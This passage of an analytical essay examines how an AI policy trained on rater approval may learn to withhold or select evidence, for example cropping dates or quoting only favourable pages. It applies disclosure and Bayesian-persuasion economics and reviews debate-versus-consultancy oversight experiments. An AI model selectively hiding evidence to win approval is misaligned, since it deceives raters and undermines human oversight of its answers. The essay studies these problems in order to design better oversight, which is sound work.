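Grossman chose a setting that favours concealment, in which the seller has no competitors to expose him and no repeat customers to lose. The policy in the training loop is in a similar position, since it alone selects what the rater sees.

The policy doesn't have to follow this reasoning itself. If raters treat an undated listing as though it were four years old, listings with dates will earn more approval, and training will make the policy show dates. This gives people who trust approval an answer to the problem that raters seldom check, because sceptical raters give less approval to a passage with something missing even if they don't call any shops.

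This argument works only if the policy cannot forge evidence. Grossman argues that laws against fraud, which stop a seller from lying, can make laws that force him to disclose unnecessary. The rule that quotations must be exact acts like a law against fraud, but it guarantees only that the page contains the quoted words, and the page itself can be wrong.

The evidence must also be easy to communicate. Grossman's own counterexample is a doctor who has made real contributions to the study of ulcers. Explaining these contributions to a patient might take four years of medical training, so the doctor may prefer to say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to understand and hard to verify. A rater who assesses answers about medicine or law will often be in the patient's position.

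### When the rater can't tell what the policy found

In the example, the rater knew that the policy had a date to show. Milgrom points out that his model makes an extreme assumption of this kind, which is in effect that the buyer can verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying the case where nobody else can verify how much data the salesman has, but doesn't pursue the idea.

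In the shop example, suppose that half of all pages have no date and that listings on these pages are right 50% of the time. A missing date may now mean either that the policy cropped it or that the page never had one. Out of 100 searches, 50 turn up a page without a date, and 25 of those listings are right. Ten searches turn up a three-year-old listing, three of them right, and ten turn up a four-year-old listing, one of them right. If the policy crops the dates from these 20 listings, 29 of the 70 undated listings are right, or about 41%.

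Unravelling stops there. A two-year-old listing earns 50% with its date and 41% without, so the policy shows the date. A three-year-old listing would earn only 30% with its date, so the policy crops the date out. The rater's estimates are correct on average, but a four-year-old listing with its date cropped out now earns 41% when an accurate estimate would be 10%.

Developers could tell raters to treat every undated listing as four years old anyway. The policy would then show every date it had, but raters would give listings from dateless pages a 10% chance of being right, when half of them are right. For questions where good evidence is often incomplete, this would discard many correct answers.

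GopherCite's raters couldn't tell whether the policy had passed over a better page. WebGPT was more promising because, as Nakano and colleagues note, someone can inspect its entire browsing process. A rater could in principle have seen, for example, that the policy opened six pages and quoted only one. The rater would then know where to look for omissions, but reading the other five pages takes time, and the record wouldn't show pages that the policy avoided by wording its searches carefully.

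### When there is room for only one quotation

A rater may know that the policy found a lot of evidence but be unable or unwilling to take it all in. Milgrom's second model covers this case. The salesman has N pieces of data, but the buyer can take in only k of them. Milgrom shows that the game has an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable pieces. The buyer correctly assumes that the unreported pieces are no more favourable than the weakest reported one, but this doesn't make the salesman report anything less favourable.

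GopherCite allowed only one quotation per answer. Suppose its policy finds three recent pages about a shop. In one case, all three list Sunday hours. In another, one lists Sunday hours and the other two list the shop as closed on Sundays. In both cases, the policy shows the rater a quotation that lists Sunday hours. A sceptical rater can mark down every answer that rests on a single page, but this lowers the reward equally in both cases and doesn't reward the policy for showing the contrary pages. The policy also still can't show the rater that all three pages agree when they do.

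In the failed-replications example, too, the policy is filling the only space available with the most favourable item, not refusing to answer a question that the rater knows to ask. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. In their laboratory experiment, designed to measure how much selection matters relative to concealment, an informed sender tries to influence a receiver by choosing verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions.

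WebGPT could attach several quotations, which leaves more room for evidence on both sides. But this helps only if raters reward the policy for including such evidence, and raters who prefer to read less are less likely to do so.

### Whether people hold silence against the sender

Full disclosure also depends on raters drawing the right conclusion from a missing date. Suppose again that every page has a date, but some raters trust the policy and judge an undated listing as average, at 50%. The other raters work out which listings the policy leaves undated.

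If 20% of raters are trusting, only the four-year-old listing benefits from being undated, and its average estimate rises from 10% to 18%. If 60% are trusting, the policy leaves both three- and four-year-old listings undated, and they receive an average estimate of 38%. The conclusion therefore doesn't require every rater to be perfectly suspicious, because a few trusting raters do little harm. But when most raters are trusting, training rewards the policy for hiding the worst evidence.

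Laboratory experiments suggest that trusting people are common. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders held private information and decided whether to reveal it to receivers. They revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told.

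The senders gained from withholding because they predicted the receivers' reactions well. In training, a reward model makes similar predictions for the policy, having learned from thousands of examples of raters' reactions. The result about feedback suggests that raters might learn to notice omissions if developers showed them what the policy had left out after each judgment. The quality checks that OpenAI and DeepMind describe compared raters' judgments with the researchers' own, which teaches raters to judge the visible evidence as a researcher would but gives them no practice at noticing omissions.

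*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could reveal two attributes of something instead of one. With two attributes, they revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one. The receivers didn't become more suspicious, so the senders were more open than they needed to be. A policy trained on real approval would probably lose any such mistaken caution, because each time it left out an unfavourable detail and raters approved anyway, training would strengthen the omission.

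The participants in these games were not rating AI answers, and raters could be more or less alert to missing information than they were. DeepMind's warning about lies may have made GopherCite's raters more suspicious. But silence is easy to notice in a simple game where the only question is whether the sender will reveal something, while a rater who reads a fluent quotation about a shop's opening hours has to think of the date before noticing that it is missing.

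Developers who use model graders can write some of this suspicion into the rubric, for instance by deducting marks when a passage about opening hours has no date. The grader then applies the same penalty to every such answer, even if it would otherwise have accepted the passage. But the rubric covers only omissions its author thought of, and a missing replication study is much harder to anticipate than a missing date.

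## The argument that an opponent who picks counter-evidence changes the outcome

A second model that searches the same sources might find omitted evidence that no rubric anticipated, such as a failed replication. People who favour this approach agree that selecting evidence for how convincing it is does harm when only one side does it. They expect much less harm if another model selects evidence for the other side and the rater sees both.

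Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method of this kind in *AI safety via debate*. Two models compete to persuade a rater, or "judge" in the debate literature. Nakano et al. and GopherCite's developers had debate in mind when they suggested training an opponent, but neither team trained its system this way.

### How an opponent changes what earns approval

Without an opponent, training pushes the policy towards whichever evidence x has the highest approval, A(x). An opponent replies with counter-evidence y, so approval now depends on both, A(x, y). The opponent earns more when approval is lower. The policy therefore does best with the evidence that keeps the most approval after the most damaging reply:

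max over x of [ min over y of A(x, y) ]

A quotation that convinces everyone until they read the next paragraph does badly here, because the opponent will show them the next paragraph.

In the opening-hours example, when raters checked one answer in ten, the old newspaper profile (B) had 84% approval and the shop's own timetable (C) had 63%. Suppose an opponent now replies to each. Against B, it looks for a newer notice that the shop has changed its hours. Against C, the best it can do is show the old profile and hope that the rater believes it. The figures after each reply are invented:

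| Passage | Approval with no opponent | After the reply, if newer notices are online | After the reply, if none are online |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, old profile | 84% | 40% | 75% |
| C, timetable | 63% | 58% | 58% |

B starts 21 points ahead, so C overtakes it only if the opponent's reply makes B lose over 21 points more than C does. If newer notices are online, the opponent can cite them. B then loses 44 points and C loses five, so training favours C's timetable. If there are no newer notices, the opponent can say only that B's profile is old, and B stays ahead.

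The method can work even if the opponent is dishonest. The opponent earns reward for discrediting good evidence as well as bad, so the method relies on bad evidence being easier to discredit. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, writing that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### Opposed interests in place of a suspicious rater

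Economists had already studied a similar problem. A single seller who can't lie will disclose everything if the buyer is suspicious enough and knows what the seller could have disclosed. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that when the buyer lacks this suspicion or knowledge, competition between informed parties can make up for it if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Having several parties isn't enough in general, because two sellers who both want the buyer to spend more may well leave out the same fault.

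In the example of the dated listings, 60% of raters trusted undated listings, so the policy gained approval by cropping the dates from three- and four-year-old ones. An opponent with access to the same page will show those dates, because they lower approval. Trusting and suspicious raters then have the same information and reach the same estimate.

An opponent also helps when some pages never had a date. Without an opponent, a rater can't tell these pages from ones whose date the policy cropped, and gives both a 41% chance of being right. The opponent reveals every old date that the policy crops, so if neither side shows a date, the rater can conclude that the page has none and correctly give it a 50% chance.

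The limit of one quotation per answer also matters less when an opponent can quote counter-evidence. Suppose an answer says that a shop opens on Sundays and quotes one of three pages about it. If all three pages list Sunday hours, the opponent has nothing to quote. If the other two say the shop is closed on Sundays, the opponent can quote one of them, and the rater can see that the sources disagree. With one quotation on each side, though, the rater still can't tell that the sources are two to one against the answer.

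These gains depend on the opponent finding what the policy left out. An opponent that is a copy of the policy may run the same searches and miss the same pages. The evidence must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which two models can't usefully debate if the judge never sees the coin.

### What debate can settle in theory

In the original debate game, two models receive a question, state their answers, which may be the same, and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debate, so users may never see the opponent whose replies shaped the evidence.

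Irving and colleagues compare this with problems in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Let H(q, x) be a quick check of whether evidence x settles question q. A model working alone can establish an answer if some x passes the check. This covers the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With an opponent, the answer stands if some x passes an extended check, H(q, x, y), for every reply y. More turns extend the method to harder problems. With perfect play and a number of turns that can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They stress that this is only an analogy for human judges and real models.

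The "for every reply" part helps with negative claims. No short quotation can prove that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but an opponent could refute it with one counterexample. GopherCite's developers suggested treating such a claim as supported if the opponent fails to find one.

They thought that statistical claims would need a stronger procedure. Irving and colleagues describe one for counting prime numbers, and it would also work for counting the Wikipedia articles about plants that contain the word "foam". Suppose there are 32,768 articles. The policy states how many contain the word, then gives a separate count for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. The policy then splits that half in the same way. After 15 rounds only one article is left, and the judge searches it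 for the word. The judge does very little work, but the opponent must know the correct counts.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only a few pixels of each image. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They couldn't fake a pixel, so the dishonest player could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest player.

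The 74.4% figure is fairer to compare with 59.4%, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits, whereas with a committed liar it chose between only two. The experiment had no version in which the liar picked every pixel, so it doesn't show how much harm one-sided selection would have done.

In most of the games the honest player lost, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not show the best proof that a 5 is not an 8, which is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. A rule that every reply must be a quotation could also keep an honest opponent from presenting the evidence it needs.

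### Experiments with one adviser and with two

Most later experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Apart from this even split, the judge is much like a rater who sees only the evidence that the policy chose.

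*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies with human judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The models, versions of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story and quote from it. Software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, and the experimenters told judges to trust only those. Both formats ran for three rounds with the same limit on total words. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgments.

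| Share of correct judgments | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then read every case in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants quoted real lines that seemed to fit and avoided the ones that would have proved them wrong. Judges often suspected that something was missing and asked about it, usually without success. They then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence or there was none. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which introduced consultancy, had a similar result. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in that study arose because the consultant obscured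 the relevant evidence.

This is strong evidence that one-sided selection causes errors even when the quotations are exact and the judge is paying attention. In debate, by contrast, the most common problem was that the model defending the right answer chose its quotations poorly. This happened in 67% of the mistaken judgments, and the model often missed a line that would have settled the question. A better opponent could have prevented many of these errors.

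Khan and colleagues also tested whether combining judgments would cancel out mistakes. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, taking a majority vote raised accuracy by four points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy, as one would expect if the consultant misled the judge the same way each time. Pooling the judgments of different people improved accuracy in both formats, so at least some of the human errors in consultancy varied from person to person.

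Stories are an easy case for debate, because the judge mainly lacks information and a single quotation can supply it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions for which the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill. Debate beat consultancy on every task. A fairer test is to compare debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate did better when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge. On the other tasks, the judges most relevant to the question gained little or nothing from debate.

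### When the model picks the answer it believes

Consultancy makes one-sided evidence look worse than it usually is, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a trained policy is wrong less often than that. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at the cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant's own choice was correct on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

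In these cases, debate no longer had a clear lead in overall accuracy. On questions with an article, judges did better with the consultant. The consultant was usually right, so judges who agreed with it were usually right too. But they found it about equally convincing when it was wrong. In debate, judges rejected a few more right answers and many more wrong ones than they did with the consultant.

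For training, the second pattern can be better even if the raters' overall accuracy is a little lower. Suppose a policy gets 85 answers in 100 right. Without an opponent, raters approve 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. With an opponent, they approve 85% and 40%. The raters judge about 82 answers correctly without the opponent and 81 with it. But the approval rate for right answers is only five percentage points higher than for wrong ones without the opponent, and 45 points higher with it, so the training signal favours right answers much more strongly when there is an opponent.

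### What happens as the models become more persuasive

If an opponent changes the incentive, optimizing for persuasion should have different effects in consultancy and debate. Khan and colleagues tested this with best-of-n, in which a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive of up to 32 candidate arguments. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did.

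Selection made models on both sides more persuasive in both formats, but not equally. In consultancy, models arguing for wrong answers gained more. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had left the models poor at defending wrong answers, so they had more room to improve. In debate, the side with the right answer gained more. Kenton and colleagues found only a weak version of this effect across a wider range of tasks. Picking the best of four arguments seemed to make debaters more persuasive, but it didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

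Both studies selected among the outputs of existing models, whereas Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to win. They rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected confidence, at the end of the debate, in the side it defended, regardless of which answer was right. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human judgments, partly because the ordinary version sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

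Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training it to persuade as a consultant produced no such improvement. This is the most direct test so far of the claim that an opponent changes what training rewards. The result supports the claim, but the gain is small and comes from one kind of question.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' speeches, one for each answer, neither written in reply to the other. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage seems to come from seeing evidence for both answers rather than from the rebuttals. Developers could get much of the benefit by asking for the best case for each answer. But the consultants had trained to persuade a judge who heard only one side, and accuracy in this format didn't rise as they became more persuasive.

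### Experiments in which debate did not help

Earlier experiments with human readers found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long passage write convincing explanations for both a right and a wrong answer. Readers who hadn't read the full passage chose the right answer no more often with these explanations than without them. When the researchers added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), readers still did about as well as those who saw no arguments.

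The later successes used similar questions, so the format and the debaters probably matter a lot. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Khan and colleagues got good results with a newer model, 16 attempts at each argument and trained judges. When they used weaker models as debaters, human judges became less accurate.

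*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with trusting the model. The researchers gave 192 people hard two-option questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. Half also saw a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer. Those who saw the debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. Even with arguments for both sides, people did no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer. The study didn't test longer debates.

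Results with model judges, which now do most of the rating, are also uneven. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. In the same study, consultancy didn't help human judges, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%. A developer who adds an opponent would have to test the particular grader as well as the debaters.

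### Raters who already have an opinion

An opponent can show the rater a decisive passage and still lose if the rater doesn't want to believe it. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, so a false answer that matches the rater's beliefs may survive any reply. Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start, and suggested using several judges, training them, or identifying questions that people can't judge reliably.

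*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this using claims about COVID-19 and judges with opposing prior beliefs. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancies. A consultant who agreed with the judge often strengthened the judge's belief whether or not it was true, while judges often resisted a consultant who disagreed. So prior beliefs didn't cancel the benefit of an opponent, though judges were still wrong about three times in ten after debates.

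Raters without a firm opinion may find false claims as persuasive as true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports this result for people who were unsure beforehand, in conversations where a model argued for either a true or a false claim. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. People often consult AI because they are unsure, which is when a one-sided case for a wrong answer is most dangerous. The study also found that truth had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when humans did, and suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. If the same thing happened in debates, a better opponent would no longer lead raters to better judgments.

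A debater can also change how an argument sounds without changing its evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) isolates this by rewriting debate speeches to vary only the wording that connects the evidence, stance and conclusion. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when the models could give only quotations, and that adding free-form argument helped the side with the wrong answer. For supported answers, this suggests limiting the opponent to quotations where possible.

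### Arguments too long to refute

An opponent may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to show where the argument for it fails. Barnes (2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. A debater offers an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the flaw, even though both may have good reason to think there is one.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each is 99% likely to be correct, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument is probably wrong. Yet any single step the opponent challenges is 99% likely to survive. A judge who accepts whatever the opponent can't refute will therefore accept many bad arguments of this kind. Rejecting every long argument would mean rejecting the good ones too. A cited report with a hundred linked claims could pose the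 same problem.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which an honest debater can always win in a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol aimed at obfuscation. Both papers prove mathematical results about idealised debaters and judges, so they don't show that a trained model can find the weak claim in a real report.

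### What the counter-evidence has to be like

In a debate, the opponent needs counter-evidence to show. If the pharmacy stopped opening on Sundays and nobody put this online, the opponent can't find a notice that refutes the old profile. The opponent also needs access to the evidence that does exist. In the story experiments, the decisive line was usually somewhere in a text of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) that both debaters could read in full. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether debate would work as well with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published scientific literature.

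The counter-evidence must also be easier to judge than the original claim. A later date or a plain contradiction is easy to understand, but a dispute over whether a failed replication used the right statistical method may leave a rater no better informed. This fits the small gains that Kenton and colleagues found when judges lacked skill rather than information. When the source is short enough to read, an opponent may be unnecessary. In the same study, judges who read the whole article were more accurate than those who watched a debate about it.

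## What a rational rater loses when the AI chooses the evidence

Often no opponent is available, and the rater sees only the evidence that the policy chose. The rater can then approve many wrong answers, even if they know how the policy selects its evidence and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A standard model in economics shows how many wrong answers such a rater can approve.

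### A prosecutor and a judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

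If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a conclusive investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

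The same arithmetic applies to supported answers. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 30 right, and the rater approves an answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right. The policy gets the most approvals by attaching convincing evidence to all 30 right answers and 30 of the 70 wrong ones, and clearly inadequate evidence to the other 40. The rater knows this pattern, so an answer with convincing evidence has a 30 in 60 chance of being right, which just meets the 50% threshold. The rater therefore approves all 60 of these answers, including the 30 wrong ones.

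If the policy attached convincing evidence to a 31st wrong answer, the chance would fall to 30 in 61, and the rater would reject everything. A rater who updates correctly must hold beliefs that average out to the starting belief, as they do here:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the beliefs a sender can produce. Under the pattern of evidence that is best for the sender, answers that the rater rejects have no chance of being right, and answers that the rater approves are just likely enough to be right for the rater to approve them.

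Suppose the rater scores 1 point for approving a right answer, −1 for approving a wrong one, and 0 for rejecting any answer. With the policy's evidence, the rater scores 30 − 30 = 0. A rater who saw no evidence and rejected everything would also score 0, while one who saw conclusive evidence would score 30. The policy's selection has therefore made the evidence worthless to the rater.

A sceptical rater, who holds missing information against the policy, can't recover this loss. In a variant of the model, the prosecutor may withhold results as long as what he reports is verifiable. This doesn't change the possible outcomes, because the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ran and draws the right conclusion from his silence. The prosecutor keeps his advantage by limiting what he finds out. A policy could do something similar by searching just hard enough to expose 40 of its wrong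 answers.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain. So with these numbers, 60% is the most approval any policy can get from a rater who reasons correctly.

### How far a trained policy resembles the prosecutor

The model's strongest assumption is usually that the sender can commit to a pattern of presenting evidence. A human prosecutor who gets a disappointing test result may be tempted to hide it or order another test. A trained policy fits the assumption better, because its parameters stay fixed from one question to the next and determine how likely it is to present each kind of evidence, given what it finds. Training also rewards average approval over many questions, which corresponds to the prosecutor's aim of maximising his conviction rate.

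Reinforcement learning can find persuasive ways of presenting information, even for a policy without any knowledge of economics. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used it to train small models to shift another model's stance on disputed claims. The reward measured how far the second model's stance moved in the desired direction, whether or not the claim was true. The second model stayed fixed throughout, much as a reward model does. Even a model with three billion parameters became significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other receiving models. However, the training rewarded persuasion directly and not approval of cited evidence.

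The likeness is much weaker on the rater's side. In the model, the receiver sees which pattern the sender has chosen. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) describes the field as studying decision-makers who "understand how information is generated". Raters lack this understanding because they see individual answers, nobody tells them how often the policy attaches convincing evidence to wrong ones, and the pattern changes during training. The model therefore shows what raters lose even when their reasoning and their knowledge of the policy are ideal.

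Developers can't work out from approval rates how many answers are correct. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors had all used the pattern of evidence that wins the most convictions, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. At the other extreme, all of the convicted defendants and nearly half of the acquitted ones were guilty, for a total of almost 70%. A developer who sees raters approve 40% of answers faces the same range for the share of answers that are correct, even if the raters reason perfectly.

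The prosecutor's gain also depends on the form of the verdict, because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. GopherCite's raters make a similar yes-or-no decision when they choose whether to tick "supported". Suppose a rater instead reported the probability that the answer was right, and the policy's reward was that probability. A rater who knew how the policy selected evidence would report 30% on average, whatever the method of selection. The policy would then have no incentive to mislead the rater, but it would have no incentive to inform them either.

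Yes-or-no verdicts also weaken the argument for full disclosure. In the example of the dated listings, full disclosure depended on a reward that rose smoothly with the rater's estimate. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that when the receiver has only a finite number of possible actions, a sender who can't commit may also withhold some information.

### When the rater can check

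So far the rater has had to rely on the policy's evidence. Now suppose the rater can pay a cost c, measured in the same points, to find out for certain whether an answer is right. Let μ be the rater's belief that it is right after seeing the evidence. The three options have these average scores:

Approve without checking: μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1

Check, then approve only if right: μ − c

Reject without checking: 0

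Approving without a check is at least as good as checking when

2μ − 1 ≥ μ − c

which simplifies to

μ ≥ 1 − c

Approving without checking must also be at least as good as rejecting, which requires μ ≥ 0.5. If c is no more than 0.5, the first condition is stricter, so the rater approves without checking only when μ is at least 1 − c. The rater checks when μ is between c and 1 − c, and rejects without checking when μ is below c.

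The policy does best by raising the rater's belief that an answer is right to exactly 1 − c. At lower beliefs, the rater either rejects the answer or checks it and approves only if it is right. The policy therefore attaches convincing evidence to all its right answers and to enough wrong ones to make up a share c of the total. With c = 0.1, 30 right answers and 3.3 wrong ones out of every 100 get this evidence. The rater approves a third of all answers, and a tenth of those approved are wrong.

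| Cost of a check | Answers approved out of 100 | Share of these that are wrong | Rater's score with the policy's evidence | Rater's score with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 33.3 | 10% | 26.7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 37.5 | 20% | 22.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 42.9 | 30% | 17.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 60 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the score of a rater who sees no evidence but can still check. When each check deducts 0.1 points, this rater checks all 100 answers, approves the 30 right ones and loses 10 points to the checks. The policy's evidence raises the rater's score by 6.7 points because it identifies 66.7 wrong answers that no longer need a check.

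These figures assume that the policy starts out less reliable than 1 − c. If the policy were right 95% of the time and the checking cost c were 0.1, the rater would approve everything without checking, and 5% of approved answers would be wrong. The checking cost is then an upper limit on the share of approved answers that are wrong, and a good policy can stay well below it.

The rater in this model never checks, because every answer is either convincing enough to approve unchecked or certainly wrong. The threat of a check is enough to limit the policy. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) explain in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* that Matysková and Montes (2023) proved a more general result. When information costs the sender nothing and the receiver can choose flexibly what to learn, the sender has an optimal policy that leaves the receiver no reason to learn more. A low rate of checking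 is therefore not a bad sign in itself. But the threat works only if the rater notices when convincing evidence becomes less reliable. If the share of convincing answers that are wrong rose from 10% to 20% without the rater noticing, the rater would go on approving them unchecked.

Random spot checks have a much weaker effect. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) treats fact-checking as a concern of the sender and relates its approach to a model by Ederer and Min (2022), in which the receiver learns the truth with a fixed probability. Suppose the rater learns the truth about 10% of answers, chosen at random. The policy still does best by attaching convincing evidence to 60 answers, half of them wrong. The spot checks catch three of the 30 wrong answers, so 27 of the 57 approved answers (47%) are wrong. Spot checks would have to cover about 89% of answers to bring that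 share down to 10%. A rater who would check any answer whose evidence falls short of 90% gets the same result without checking anything, because the policy has to meet that standard.

A rater with more to lose from mistakes will also set a higher standard. If the rater loses L points instead of 1 for approving a wrong answer, the same derivation shows that a share c/L of approved answers is wrong, as long as c is small enough for checks to be worth using. With L = 5 and c = 0.1, only 2% of approved answers are wrong. Without checks, the rater would approve an answer once they believed it had a 5/6 chance of being right, and one in six approved answers would still be wrong. The economist Robertson finds that a prosecutor benefits from persuasion even against an extremely loss-averse judge, provided he doesn't underestimate her loss aversion. A policy trained on thousands of verdicts has a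 good chance of learning how much evidence its raters want.

Developers can set a high standard directly. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention in a footnote that a receiver could force full disclosure by committing to take the sender's least preferred action unless the evidence was conclusive. An ordinary judge can't credibly commit to this, because she prefers to convict once she thinks guilt more likely than innocence, though a model grader with a written rubric can. If the rubric requires 90% certainty, at most 10% of approved answers will be wrong, even when nobody can check anything. But the grader must be able to tell how reliable each kind of evidence is, and it will reject every answer that the sources can't support with that much certainty.

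### Cheaper checks do not always help

Lower checking costs always help the rater in the table, but Lukyanov and Safaryan show that this can fail when providing information is costly to the sender. In their model, receivers have different private costs of checking, and the sender's cost rises with how informative the evidence is. A check hurts the sender if it overturns an approval, but helps if a receiver who was about to reject something finds that it is good. If checking costs fall, the sender may provide less information and leave receivers to make these favourable discoveries themselves.

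For some ranges of difficulty, making checking easier leads the sender to stop providing any information. Receivers then check more often, but the extra checks don't make up for the lost information, so receivers end up less informed, and both they and the sender are worse off.

A policy can face similar pressure to provide less evidence, because finding another page takes more search steps and quoting it makes the answer longer, which raters who prefer to read less may penalise. The policy might then learn to give bare answers and rely on diligent raters to confirm the right ones. However, the result depends on the details of the model. In Matysková and Montes's simpler setting, with two possible states, two actions and no effort needed to provide information, making learning easier never leaves the receiver worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan describe a model by Yang (2026) in which, when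 all states are equally likely, easier or more effective checks never reduce the chance of a correct final decision.

### Why correct reasoning limits the harm

A rater who updates correctly is never worse off on average with evidence than without it, however the policy selects that evidence, because the rater could always ignore it. Individual answers can still mislead the rater, as in the 30 wrong approvals in the basic case, but gains on other answers must at least balance those losses. If evidence leaves a rater worse off on average, the rater must be making a mistake. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about persuasion in general, writing that systematic harm to receivers would suggest "limited rationality may be at play".

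They apply similar reasoning to lobbyists who pay for research. In one simple example, a lobbyist facing a rational politician should commission either a completely revealing study or none. Yet studies funded by an industry often seem to favour that industry. This may be because the intended audience isn't fully rational, the lobbyist can't commit to leaving the results alone, or the example misdescribes the lobbyist's interests.

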